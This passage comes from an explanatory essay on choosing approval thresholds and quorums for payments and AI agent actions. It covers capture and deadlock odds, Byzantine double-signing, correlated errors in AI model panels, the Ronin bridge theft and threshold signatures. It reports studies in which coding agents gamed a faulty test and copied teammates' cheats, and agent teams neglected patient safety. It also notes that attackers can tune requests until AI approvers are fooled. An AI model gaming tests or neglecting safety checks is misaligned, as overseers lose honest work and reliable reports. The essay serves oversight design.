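Honest members also approve bad requests by mistake. The capture formula covers these errors if p is the chance that a member approves a bad request and A is multiplied by the number of bad requests expected each year. People may misread invoices far more often than they lose keys. If p were 0.20, the fourth signature in a five-member group would be worth requiring at a cost ratio of 1.4, instead of 65.

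In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) analyse this kind of mistake in panels of AI models. They weigh the harm of accepting a bad item against the harm of rejecting a good one, given how common bad items are. They prove that as the harm of accepting a bad item grows, the best threshold rises or stays the same.

The researchers tested the method on 174,384 votes by 28 language models checking factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions. They estimated each model's error rates on half the items and measured the panels' losses on the other half. Choosing k according to the losses from errors, while assuming the errors were independent, reduced the average loss from 60.25 under simple majority voting to 52.50 (losses are multiplied by 100). Allowing for errors that the models shared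 reduced it further, to 50.77, and changed the chosen threshold in about 41% of cases. Most of the gain therefore came from weighing the losses, which a group can do without measuring how its members' errors are related. The models faced benchmark questions and no attacker, so the results provide little evidence about theft.

*Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* also minimises the combined cost of theft and lock-out. In its model, the best threshold rises when keys become either harder to steal or easier for their owners to keep. The binomial formulas give the same result for keys that are easier to keep. If q falls from 0.10 to 0.02, requiring a fourth signature out of five is worthwhile when theft costs about 3 times as much as lock-out, instead of 65 times. But the formulas give the opposite result for keys that are harder to steal. If p falls from 0.05 to 0.01, the ratio needed to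 justify the fourth signature rises to about 7,400, so a group with such keys usually needs fewer signatures.

The two models give different results because they represent security differently. *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* assumes that better security makes the attacker's chance of success fall faster as the threshold rises, so each extra signature prevents more theft. In the binomial model, where members are independent, better security makes capture rare already, so an extra signature prevents less. The binomial model describes a group of separate keyholders more directly, and a group that buys its members safer hardware doesn't need to raise k in response.

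A k-of-n rule also treats all members as interchangeable, which is wasteful if some are much more reliable than others. In *Asynchronous Authentication*, Mouallem and Eyal (2023) consider any rule that combines keys with "and" and "or". One example is the payment condition in *Quantifying Trust*, which requires the assistant and either the human or the underwriter. Given each key's chance of being lost or leaked, their algorithm finds a rule whose chance of success is within a chosen margin of the best possible.

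They prove that no useful rule of this kind matches or beats another in every situation, so the choice always depends on the estimates. They also found that adding a few easily lost passwords to a cryptocurrency wallet's well-kept keys could reduce its chance of failure by orders of magnitude, if the rule accounted for the passwords' unreliability. The cooperative could likewise give an unreliable member a smaller role instead of leaving them out, though complicated rules are harder for members to understand and check.

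### What larger groups cost in time and attention

A larger group is not always slower, because the executor waits only for the fastest k members. Suppose each member takes six hours to respond on average and is equally likely to respond in any hour. The average wait for k approvals is then

6 × [1/n + 1/(n−1) + … + 1/(n−k+1)] hours.

This gives a wait of 5.0 hours for 2-of-3 and 4.7 hours for 3-of-5, so the larger group is slightly faster. The wait rises to 7.6 hours for 9-of-12 and 11 hours for 3-of-3, which needs approval from its slowest member.

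AI members can respond much faster. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) tested a panel of AI validators on 500 scenarios in which an agent proposed changes to computer infrastructure, such as opening a firewall. The panel added a median delay of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on how risky the change was. In tests that left out ambiguous cases, it approved 0.3% of unsafe changes, compared with 18.5% for a single validator. The improvement did not come from the number of validators alone, because the panel also had to include different kinds of model and some specialist validators could veto a change.

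Members have limited attention for reviewing requests. If they share the work evenly, each reviews a fraction k/n of the requests, so an agent that makes 100 requests a week gives each member of a 3-of-5 group 60 reviews. Adding members at the same k would reduce each member's load, but it would also make it easier to capture k of them.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers become less thorough as they see more of an agent's work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Reviewers made 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. The median time before a review arrived rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which may reflect a growing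 backlog.

The agents' code may have improved, which would make approving more of it reasonable. Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly, but they found that the typical size of the changes stayed about the same and that approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. Reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less, which fits declining care better than a well-founded increase in trust. The study did not examine groups that needed several approvals.

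*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends capping the number of reviews per person and tracking how long requests wait, how many each reviewer approves per hour and how many deliberately planted errors each reviewer catches. If the load exceeds the limit, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

Schrock's concern that larger groups spread responsibility has a parallel in physical security. Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that hiring more guards for US nuclear sites could make the sites less secure. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system to test three of Sagan's explanations: a single error can defeat several guards, guards may leave the work to one another, and people may take more risks because they feel protected. The simulation supported two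 of the three.

Under the capture formula, moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 reduces the chance of capture from 0.73% to 0.12% if p stays at 0.05. But if being in a larger group made members less careful and raised p to about 0.094, that benefit would disappear.

### Preventing contradictory approvals

A group can also approve two contradictory things even if no honest member changes their mind. Suppose two roofers quote for the same job, and the cooperative's original three members should approve only one contract. The treasurer signs the first roofer's contract, the accountant signs the second's, and the dishonest chair signs both, so both contracts have two signatures and are valid.

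A 2-of-3 threshold can stop one dishonest member from stealing money alone, but it cannot stop that member from helping to create contradictory approvals. Computer scientists call a member Byzantine if it may behave in any way, including telling different people different things. Preventing such double-signing requires a stricter condition than the earlier n ≥ 2c+1, which covers only theft and refusals to sign.

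Suppose f members may sign both of two conflicting actions, while honest members sign at most one. Two quorums of k members contain 2k signatures in total, but there are only n members, so at least 2k−n people must have signed both. If that overlap could consist entirely of the f dishonest members, both actions could pass. To guarantee at least one honest person in it, the group needs

2k − n ≥ f + 1.

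That honest person would have refused to sign the second action, so the two quorums cannot both exist. The dishonest members might also refuse to sign anything, and the honest ones have to be able to act without them:

k ≤ n − f.

The first condition requires k to be at least (n+f+1)/2, and the second limits it to n−f. A suitable k can exist only if (n+f+1)/2 ≤ n−f, which simplifies to

n ≥ 3f + 1.

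These conditions are standard in distributed computing. *Exploring Adaptive Byzantine Quorum Systems to Improve Latency in the WAN* (2026) attributes the two underlying requirements, consistency and availability, to Malkhi and Reiter. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) gives the same minimum quorum size, (n+f+1)/2.

The smallest group that can withstand one double-signer has n = 4, k = 3 and f = 1. Any two quorums share at least 2 × 3 − 4 = 2 members, at least one of whom is honest. If the cooperative added a fourth member, the dishonest chair would need two honest signatures for each roofer, four in total, but there would be only three honest members. If the chair refused to sign anything, the other three could still approve a contract. *Odontoceti* (2025) applies the same counting argument to larger groups. With n = 3f+1 and k = 2f+1, two conflicting quorums would need 2f+2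 honest members, but there are only 2f+1.

The cooperative's 3-of-5 rule fails this test because two quorums may share only one person, who could sign twice and help approve both roofers. The 4-of-5 rule passes because any two quorums share at least three people, so one double-signer isn't enough to get both roofers approved. The other four members can still act if that person refuses to sign.

A 3-of-4 group can withstand one double-signer, but two or more corrupt members can produce contradictory approvals. With p = 0.05, the probability of having at least two is 1.4%. Capturing the group takes at least three, which has a probability of only 0.048%. Choosing f means deciding how many corrupt members to plan for, so a group should check how likely it is to have more than that.

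AI agents that coordinate among themselves face the same limits. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, adopts both conditions for groups of software agents and notes that a simple majority can fail with a single double-signer. A group of five agents can withstand only one double-signer, and a group of three cannot withstand any. Goujon therefore also requires a separate enforcement point to check that each action is authorised before the agents' decisions take effect.

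The shortcut of setting the quorum to 2f+1 is sufficient when n is exactly 3f+1, but not in larger groups with the same f. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with ten agents, up to two of them faulty, that used a quorum of five, although the paper's own proof requires seven.

Many groups do not need the stricter condition, because a single executor can prevent contradictions. If the cooperative's bank records that the roofing job has been awarded, it can refuse a second contract no matter who signed it. A multisig can do the same by numbering its transactions and executing only one with each number. The stricter condition matters when different people or systems accept approvals separately. For example, if election trustees could sign two different results, one newspaper might publish the first and another the second.

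### Testing a formula proposed for AI agents

In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, Fernandez (2026) designs a signed record for deciding what happens after an AI agent halts and cannot safely restart itself. Named people can let it resume, refuse, or change the baseline it operates under. For important decisions, Fernandez suggests requiring k of n signatures and writes that k = ⌈n/2⌉ + 1, where n/2 is rounded up, gives "a majority quorum with Byzantine tolerance".

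The formula does not provide that tolerance for every group size. If n is even, k is n/2 + 1, and any two quorums are guaranteed to share only 2k − n = 2 members. If n is odd, k is (n+3)/2, and they share at least three. This guaranteed overlap does not grow with n, so the formula can withstand at most one double-signer when n is even and two when n is odd.

| n | k under the formula | Most double-signers any threshold can withstand (f) | Smallest k that withstands them |
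|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 8 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| 22 | 12 | 7 | 15 |

With three members, the formula requires unanimity, so one absent person can prevent a restart. The formula works at n = 7 with f = 2 but first falls short at n = 8. At n = 7, any two groups of five share at least three people, and the five honest members can act alone.

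At n = 10 with f = 3, the formula gives k = 6. Suppose three of the seven honest members vote to restart the agent and three others vote to keep it off. The three dishonest members can sign both decisions, giving each one six signatures. With k = 7, each decision would need four honest signatures, and with only seven honest members the two could not both pass. Raising k from 6 to 7 also raises the chance of deadlock from 0.16% to 1.3% when q = 0.10.

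Fernandez proves only that an attacker with fewer than k keys cannot produce a valid record, except with negligible probability. This holds for any k and does not depend on the formula. The paper's experiment ran 7,000 events with three registered keys and had no false acceptances. It tested missing signatures, a forged signature and one key counted twice, but not a member signing two conflicting decisions.

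Fernandez's software offers some protection against contradictory decisions. Every halt has a unique identifier, and once the verifier has accepted a decision about a halt, it rejects any other decision with the same identifier. If one verifier received both the restart and the refusal, it would accept only the first to arrive. Two verifiers with separate records could each accept a different one, so an organisation that runs several should make them share a record or set k to at least (n+f+1)/2.

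## Choosing the members

The formulas for capture and deadlock assume that members fail independently, but often they don't. If the cooperative's five members all sign on the same make of phone, a thief who finds one flaw in it may get all five keys. If they all read the same misleading summary, they may all make the same mistake. A group should therefore choose people and machines that are unlikely to fail together.

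### What members share

| What members share | How one event can affect several of them |
|---|---|
| Employer | A manager tells staff to sign, or a thief breaks into the company's network |
| Type of device | One flaw exposes the keys on every device of that type |
| Signing software | An altered program displays a harmless payment while members sign a theft |
| Information source | Everyone relies on the same forged invoice |
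| AI model | One misleading request fools every copy |
| Model provider | An outage or a bad update affects all the provider's models |
| Prompt | A gap in the instructions makes every AI member miss the same thing |

Election trustees who run identical software face this danger, as do DAO voters who consult the same AI model.

Let g be the yearly chance of a common-cause failure that hands an attacker at least k members. The total chance of capture is then

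g + (1−g) × P(capture),

where P(capture) comes from the formula for independent members. For a 3-of-5 group with p = 0.05, P(capture) is 0.12%. If g is 1%, the total is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00116, or about 1.1%, which is nearly ten times as high.

Adding members does little about this. Moving from 3-of-5 to 4-of-7 cuts the independent part of the risk to a sixth, but the total only falls from 1.11% to 1.02%. Halving g instead would bring the total down to 0.62%. Shared failures also cause deadlocks. A 1% chance that an outage has cut off three of the five members when a request arrives raises the chance of deadlock from 0.86% to 1.8%.

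A group can look for these weaknesses by counting how many members give the same answer in each row of the table. In a k-of-n group, one event could capture the group if k members share an answer, and could deadlock it if n−k+1 do. Both limits are three in a 3-of-5 group. In a 4-of-5 group, an outage at one internet provider could cause a deadlock if just two members depend on it.

Five different signing programs have more flaws between them than one does, but a flaw in one of the five would expose only one key, which is less than a quorum.

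### The Ronin bridge

On 23 March 2022, thieves took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a token pegged to the dollar, from the Ronin bridge. The bridge moved assets between Ethereum and the blockchain used by the game Axie Infinity. Withdrawals needed signatures from five of the bridge's nine validators, the computers that confirmed transactions.

The game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of the nine validators. Ronin's *Back to Building*, the operator's account of the theft, explains that the attackers compromised an employee through targeted phishing and used that access to reach the company's validators. The fifth signature came from Axie DAO, which in November 2021 had let Sky Mavis sign transactions on its behalf to cope with a surge of users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, so anyone inside Sky Mavis's systems could still obtain the DAO's signature.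 The company noticed the theft six days after it happened, when a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, hackers based in North Korea. The operator's accounts do not mention an AI agent.

Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) calls the small number of validators the root cause. How the keys were distributed seems more important. Suppose every organisation has a 5% chance of losing control of its keys. If nine organisations held one key each, the chance of losing at least five keys would be 0.0033%. If one organisation held four of the nine, the chance would be 1.1%, about 340 times as high. With the forgotten permission, breaking into Sky Mavis was enough, so the chance was 5%, the same as if a single key had protected the bridge.

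The operator originally chose a threshold of five because some validators kept falling behind the rest of the network. After the theft, it raised the threshold to eight. That made capture much harder, but any two missing validators could now block withdrawals, and Sky Mavis could block them alone. If each validator were independently unavailable 10% of the time, the chance of deadlock would rise from 0.09% to 22.5%. The company also planned to add validators, which helps only if other organisations run them.

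A group should record who owns each key and who can cause it to sign, and check that record whenever a temporary signing arrangement ends. This matters for AI agents because members may give an assistant standing permission to sign for them. If three members of a 3-of-5 group give the same assistant this permission, whoever controls the assistant has a quorum.

### Panels of AI models

Adding AI members to a panel costs little, but nine models may give far fewer than nine independent judgments.

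Copies of one model are the worst choice of members, and three copies should count as one member. In the approval experiments by Li and Hai, repeated runs of the same model had a median correlation of 1.00 on the researchers' measure of shared judgment. Taking a majority of three runs reduced the average loss by only 0.001.

Different models also share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random guessing. Mistakes were more alike among models from the same company, but also among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Picking the best model from each company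 may therefore produce less variety than expected.

A standard formula turns this overlap into an effective number of independent members. If ρ is the average correlation between members' errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones, then

effective members = n / [1 + (n−1)ρ].

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent ones. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones.

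A unanimous vote was also weaker evidence than it would have been if the models' errors were independent. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges with the same error rates would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

Newer models still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which gives the three an effective number of about 1.4 independent judges. Eleven models, some strong and some weak, had an effective number of 3.8. The majority of the three strong models was nevertheless right more often than the majority of the eleven on that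 test (93.3% against 91.5%), while the larger panel did better on a second test. The effective number measures a panel's variety but not its accuracy, which also matters.

In a simple model of how a correlation of 0.56 could affect a threshold, three AI members each approve 10% of bad requests. All three give the same verdict on 56% of requests and judge the rest independently.

| Rule | Bad requests approved if errors are independent | Bad requests approved with a correlation of 0.56 |
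|---|---|---|
| One model | 10% | 10% |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 6.8% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.1% | 5.6% |

In this example, requiring unanimity cuts the risk of a bad approval by less than half compared with using one model, when it should cut the risk by a factor of 100.

A single good model is sometimes better than a panel. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting did not reliably select the correct answer. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

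He and Yu's panel did much better than a single validator, but its specialists had a veto, so one model that noticed a problem could block a change even if the others missed it. This suggests giving AI members different jobs and information instead of asking several models the same question. For the roofer's invoice, one model could compare the price with the contract while another checked the bank details against an earlier payment.

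None of the studies of shared errors included an attacker. Someone who can test a request against the same models in advance can keep changing it until all of them wrongly approve it, so results on ordinary benchmark questions may understate the risk.

### Agents that learn from one another

Members' errors can also become more alike after the members are chosen, if they see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass, and were told not to write code just to satisfy the test. An honest agent could either submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault.

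Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

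The experiment closest to an approval system added an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated, though the record nearly always marked it as rejected. A strict approver can therefore stop a bad action, yet other agents may still copy it after seeing the refused request. Organisations could keep refused requests out of the agents' shared memory, but Vaid did not test whether that works.

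The timing of a warning also mattered. When the record did not mark the cheat as accepted, a warning from an honest agent in the team chat reduced cheating to 20%. After the cheat had been accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning. If approvers behave similarly, a member's objection should reach the others before the action goes through.

Vaid's experiments give a reason to collect verdicts separately, but they don't establish that an AI member would copy another member's approval, because the agents were writing code and none of them voted on someone else's request. For some high-value actions, Schrock instead recommends showing each member the earlier members' decisions, because a dishonest system could otherwise show different members different versions of the request. A group could get most of both benefits by having members record their verdicts privately, then compare what they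 saw before the executor acts.

### When everyone leaves the checking to someone else

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine, each with a project manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents had to build software that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The agents could not do both, so the researchers could see which goal they sacrificed.

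Teams often sacrificed safety. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 5 points or less with two older models. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models tested, at 3 points, so a model's results in one task were a poor guide to its results in the other.

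The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, though the link was weaker in the news task.

Some teams required a reviewer to approve each part before the programmer could finish it, but this did not reliably help. The researchers tried assigned reviewers, programmers who reviewed one another, and review by the manager, and also tried telling reviewers to focus on safety. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system, and one programmer became responsible for meeting them, with authority to change anyone's work.

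All the agents were Claude models, and each reviewer approved one part of the software. In a k-of-n group, several members approve the same action, so they may be less likely to overlook the whole. But members who divide up the checking can recreate the problem. The treasurer might check the roofer's price and the accountant the bank details, each assuming the other has confirmed that the roof was repaired. The cooperative could make one of them responsible for the complete request and write down what that person has to check. It would still need the second signature, because one person can be bribed or deceived.

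### Human, AI and mixed panels

People also make the same mistakes as each other, but perhaps less often than AI models do. Kohli estimated that a panel of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the tasks where nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5. Kohli treated the people as interchangeable, and the tasks involved judging sentences rather than payments.

A stronger reason to mix people and models is that they make different mistakes. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined doctors' diagnoses of 2,133 written cases with those of five models from 2023 and 2024. Mixed groups outperformed groups of only doctors or only models. When a model failed to list the right diagnosis, an individual doctor listed it 30–38% of the time. Two models tended to agree more than a model and a doctor did, especially when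 both were wrong.

Today's models are much more accurate, which could leave people with fewer mistakes to catch. In the fact-checking experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a majority of human raters was right 80.6% of the time and an AI 87.7%. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when the cases where the AI was unsure went to people. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar benefit on 122 difficult items when it compared mixed methods with individual people, but no statistically significant differences when it used majority votes instead. Adding AI may therefore help little when a group already has several careful people.

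Mixed panels can also save effort. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a method in which one person and an AI decide separately, and a second person is called in only when they disagree. Across six existing datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection, this method was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority of three people and required 28–44% fewer human decisions. The method worked best when the person and the AI were about equally accurate and made different mistakes.

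For approvals, this method amounts to a 2-of-3 rule with two people and one AI, so an attacker who deceives the AI needs to deceive only one person. That may be acceptable for checking a photograph but is risky for approving a transfer that empties a bank account. The person and the AI also have to judge separately. If every human member reads the same assistant's summary before signing, the panel may be little better than the assistant alone.

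Even if people add little accuracy, they can protect a group from failures that affect all its AI members, such as a provider's outage. They can also call the roofer or go and look at the roof.

### An AI with a veto

An AI member can help block bad actions without making them easier to approve. Suppose three people each approve 5% of bad requests and are unavailable for 10% of good ones, while an AI approves 30% of bad requests and wrongly blocks 5% of good ones. If all their errors are independent, the results are as follows.

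| Rule | Bad requests approved | Good requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Two of three people | 0.73% | 2.8% |
| Any two of the three people and the AI | 4.8% | 0.24% |
| Two of three people, and the AI can veto | 0.22% | 7.7% |
| Any three of the three people and the AI | 0.23% | 4.0% |

If the AI gets an ordinary vote and the threshold isn't raised, bad approvals become more than six times as likely, because once the AI is deceived, only one person also has to approve. If the AI instead gets a veto that doesn't count towards k, two people still have to approve, and the AI can only make the rule stricter. However, a faulty AI can then block everything, and an attacker may be able to trigger the veto.

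The last rule in the table lets two people approve an action with the AI's support, or all three approve it without the AI. It stops almost as many bad requests as the absolute veto and blocks about half as many good ones. More generally, a group that adds AI members to a human k-of-n rule can raise k by one for each AI, so that the original number of people still has to agree.

### Roles and nested quorums

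A role requirement specifies which kinds of member must approve. Schrock's specification lists each eligible person with a role and rejects even a valid signature from anyone not on the list for that action. One of its examples requires a programme officer, an authorising official and an inspector general. Members can also refuse by signing a denial, which cannot later become an approval. This gives the organisation evidence of an objection rather than just a missing signature.

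A nested quorum lets a whole group act as one member, whose approval counts once the group has met its own threshold. *Encoding your org chart in policy with nested key quorums* (Soon, 2026) describes this feature in software from the wallet company Privy. For example, a large transfer might need separate quorums from the finance team and the executives. The article is a vendor's description of its own product, so it is better evidence that the feature exists than that it improves security.

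Requiring approval from each of two committees can make capture less likely than a flat rule does. Suppose a cooperative creates a finance committee and a residents' committee, each with three members, and a payment needs two approvals from each. Capture and approval both take four people, as they would under a flat 4-of-6 rule. If each member independently has a 5% chance of being captured (p = 0.05) and a 10% chance of being missing (q = 0.10), the chance of capture is 0.0053% under the nested rule and 0.0086% under the flat one. The nested rule has a higher chance of deadlock, 5.5% compared with 1.6%, because two missing people on the same committee can block a payment.

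The difference is much larger when one whole committee is corrupt. Under the flat rule, its three members need only one accomplice among the other committee's three, and an attacker has a 14% chance of controlling at least one of them. Under the nested rule they need two, and the chance falls to 0.73%. Nested quorums therefore help most when members of the same body are likely to fail together. If Ronin had counted all of Sky Mavis's validators as one approval, the company's four keys would not have brought the thieves so close to a quorum.

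Nesting can also hide a low threshold. If any two of three committees can approve an action, and each committee needs two of its three members, four people out of nine are enough. Before adopting a nested rule, a group should work out the smallest set of people who can approve an action and check whether anyone sits on more than one committee.

### False identities, collusion and coercion

Counting members correctly depends on how people join. Schrock's specification requires the approvers to have different names and different keys, and it bars whoever starts an action from approving it. This stops one key from counting twice, but a person who enrols under two names with two phones can still pass both checks. If an action needs k approvals, someone who holds s identities needs only k−s other people to approve it. In a 3-of-5 group, for example, someone with two identities needs one accomplice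 instead of two.

Software cannot detect from the signatures alone that one person controls several members, so the group has to check for this at enrolment. For example, two existing members could meet each new member in person and check an official document, and someone outside the group could review the list once a year. AI agents make the problem worse because one operator can create hundreds of them, each with its own name and key. A group should treat all the agents controlled by one person or company as a single member.

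Real people can also agree to cheat. A thief who stands to gain €40,000 can offer two members up to €20,000 each, or three members up to about €13,300 each, so a higher threshold makes bribery less attractive but does not prevent it. Members who answer to different organisations may find it harder to agree on a theft, and are more likely to lose something if it is discovered.

Coercion is easier when members live or work together, because an attacker can threaten them all at once. A group can choose members in different places and avoid publishing their addresses. An execution delay may also let a member who signed under threat cancel once they are safe. Keeping members' names secret would make them harder to find, but would also prevent residents or voters from checking whether they are independent.

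Conflicts of interest are more common. If the chair's brother owns the roofing company, the chair should not vote on its invoice. In a 3-of-5 group this leaves four members, and if three still have to sign, the chance of deadlock rises from 0.86% to 5.2%. Lowering the threshold to two would avoid most deadlocks but raise the chance of capture from 0.12% to 1.4%. Appointing a substitute in advance keeps the 3-of-5 rule. The group should also agree in advance which financial and family ties disqualify someone, because otherwise a dishonest member could remove honest ones by accusing them of conflicts.

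AI members can have a similar bias unintentionally. When Kim and colleagues used models to mark other models' answers, the markers overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because they marked wrong answers as right when they made the same mistakes. An agent's requests should therefore go to at least one member that uses a model from a different company than the agent's, as well as to people who don't depend on the agent for their information.

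## Choosing how the threshold is enforced

Once a group has chosen its members and threshold, it needs a mechanism to count approvals and block the action if there are too few. This can be a multisig, a threshold signature or an ordinary server that checks signed approvals before it acts. All three can enforce a 3-of-5 rule, but they fail in different ways.

### How each mechanism works

Suppose the cooperative keeps its money in a 3-of-5 multisig, which is run by a program called a contract. The contract stores the threshold and the five members' public keys, which anyone can use to check signatures made with the matching private keys. The agent drafts the payment to the roofer, and each member who agrees signs it with their private key. Anyone, including the agent, can then submit the payment with the signatures attached. If every signature matches this payment and a listed key, and the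 signatures come from at least three different keys, the contract sends the money.

With a threshold signature, the account has a single public key, as if it had one owner. Each member holds a share of the matching private key. When three members agree to a payment, their computers exchange a few messages and produce one ordinary signature. The blockchain checks that signature like any other and needs no special program.

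In the third arrangement, members sign the request with ordinary keys, and an executor outside the blockchain counts the signatures. Once there are enough, the executor acts with its own credential, such as a bank login or a master key. Schrock's specification follows this pattern. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026) describes the same pattern at some firms that store digital assets for clients. These firms often keep the master key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs without releasing the key.

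| | Multisig contract | Threshold signature | Signed approvals and an executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see which members approved | Usually anyone who reads the blockchain | Outsiders see one signature and no names | Anyone with access to the executor's records |
| How the group changes a member | The contract replaces one public key in its list | The members create new shares or move the money to a new key | An administrator or a quorum edits the executor's list |
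| Where the check runs | On the computers that run the blockchain | On the members' own computers | On the organisation's server or security module |
| What happens if that place is compromised | A flaw in the contract can release the money without k signatures | An attacker who gets k shares can sign without the members | An attacker can use the executor's credential and ignore the approvals |

Public approvals let a cooperative's residents check that three different members signed, but they also show a briber whom to approach. A threshold signature hides which members signed from both residents and bribers. If the group uses one, its members should keep a separate signed record of their decisions, or nobody will be able to tell later who approved a bad payment.

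The executor's weakness is easy to overlook because the organisation does collect k approvals. *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization* (Porechna, 2026) asks whether any one participant or component in a design could authorise an action alone. A security module that holds the whole key fails this test, however many approvals it normally requires. A multisig with k of at least two passes, as long as no module or administrator can bypass the owners.

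### Splitting a secret into shares

Threshold signatures build on a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979 for dividing a secret. The method uses the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

Suppose the cooperative wants to split the secret number 7 between the treasurer, the chair and the accountant so that any two of them can recover it. Someone they trust, called the dealer, picks a random slope, in this case 3, which gives the line

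f(x) = 7 + 3x (modulo 11).

"Modulo 11" means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The treasurer receives f(1) = 10, the chair receives f(2) = 2 (the remainder of 13), and the accountant receives f(3) = 5 (the remainder of 16). The secret is f(0), which the dealer gives to nobody.

If the treasurer and the chair compare shares, they can see that the line goes from 10 to 2 in one step. That is a change of −8, which equals 3 modulo 11. Going one step back from the treasurer's point gives 10 − 3 = 7. The same calculation in one line is

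f(0) = 2 × f(1) − f(2) = 20 − 2 = 18 = 7 (modulo 11).

Other pairs use different multipliers and get the same answer. For the chair and the accountant, the calculation is 3 × 2 − 2 × 5 = −4, which is again 7 modulo 11.

The treasurer knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope. For example, a secret of 0 requires a slope of 10, and a secret of 4 requires a slope of 6. Since the dealer chose the slope at random from all eleven, the share leaves every secret as likely as it was before. A faster computer doesn't help, because the share by itself contains no information about the secret. Real systems replace 11 with a prime about 78 digits long, and a threshold of three needs a parabola instead of a line.

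Shamir's method protects a secret in storage, but to sign with it, two members would have to combine their shares on one machine, which would then hold the complete key. Anyone who controlled that machine could copy the key and sign alone from then on. The dealer has also seen the whole key.

### Signing without rebuilding the key

Threshold signing avoids both problems by having each member do part of the calculation. This is simplest for Schnorr signatures, a type that Bitcoin accepts. An ordinary signer picks a one-time random number r. The software then computes a public number e, called the challenge, from the message, the public key and a disguised form of r. The main part of the signature is

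s = r + e × key.

The treasurer and the chair can compute s without assembling the key. Their shares are 10 and 2, and the key is 2 × 10 − 2, so the treasurer is responsible for the 2 × 10 and the chair for the −2. Suppose the challenge is 4, the treasurer's random number is 5 and the chair's is 9. Modulo 11, they calculate:

- Treasurer: 5 + 4 × (2 × 10) = 85 = 8
- Chair: 9 + 4 × (−2) = 1

The sum is 9. Someone with the whole key and the combined random number, 5 + 9 = 14 = 3 (mod 11), would get 3 + 4 × 7 = 31, which is also 9 (mod 11). The two members have made the same signature, and each has revealed only a result in which a random number hides their share. They need new random numbers for every signature, because if the treasurer used 5 again with a different challenge, anyone who saw both results could work out the treasurer's share.

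The members can also create the key without a dealer. Each member draws a random line and privately sends every other member the point meant for them. Each then adds the points they received to the point they kept from their own line. These totals lie on a new line, which is the sum of all the members' lines. Its value at zero is the key, which nobody has ever known.

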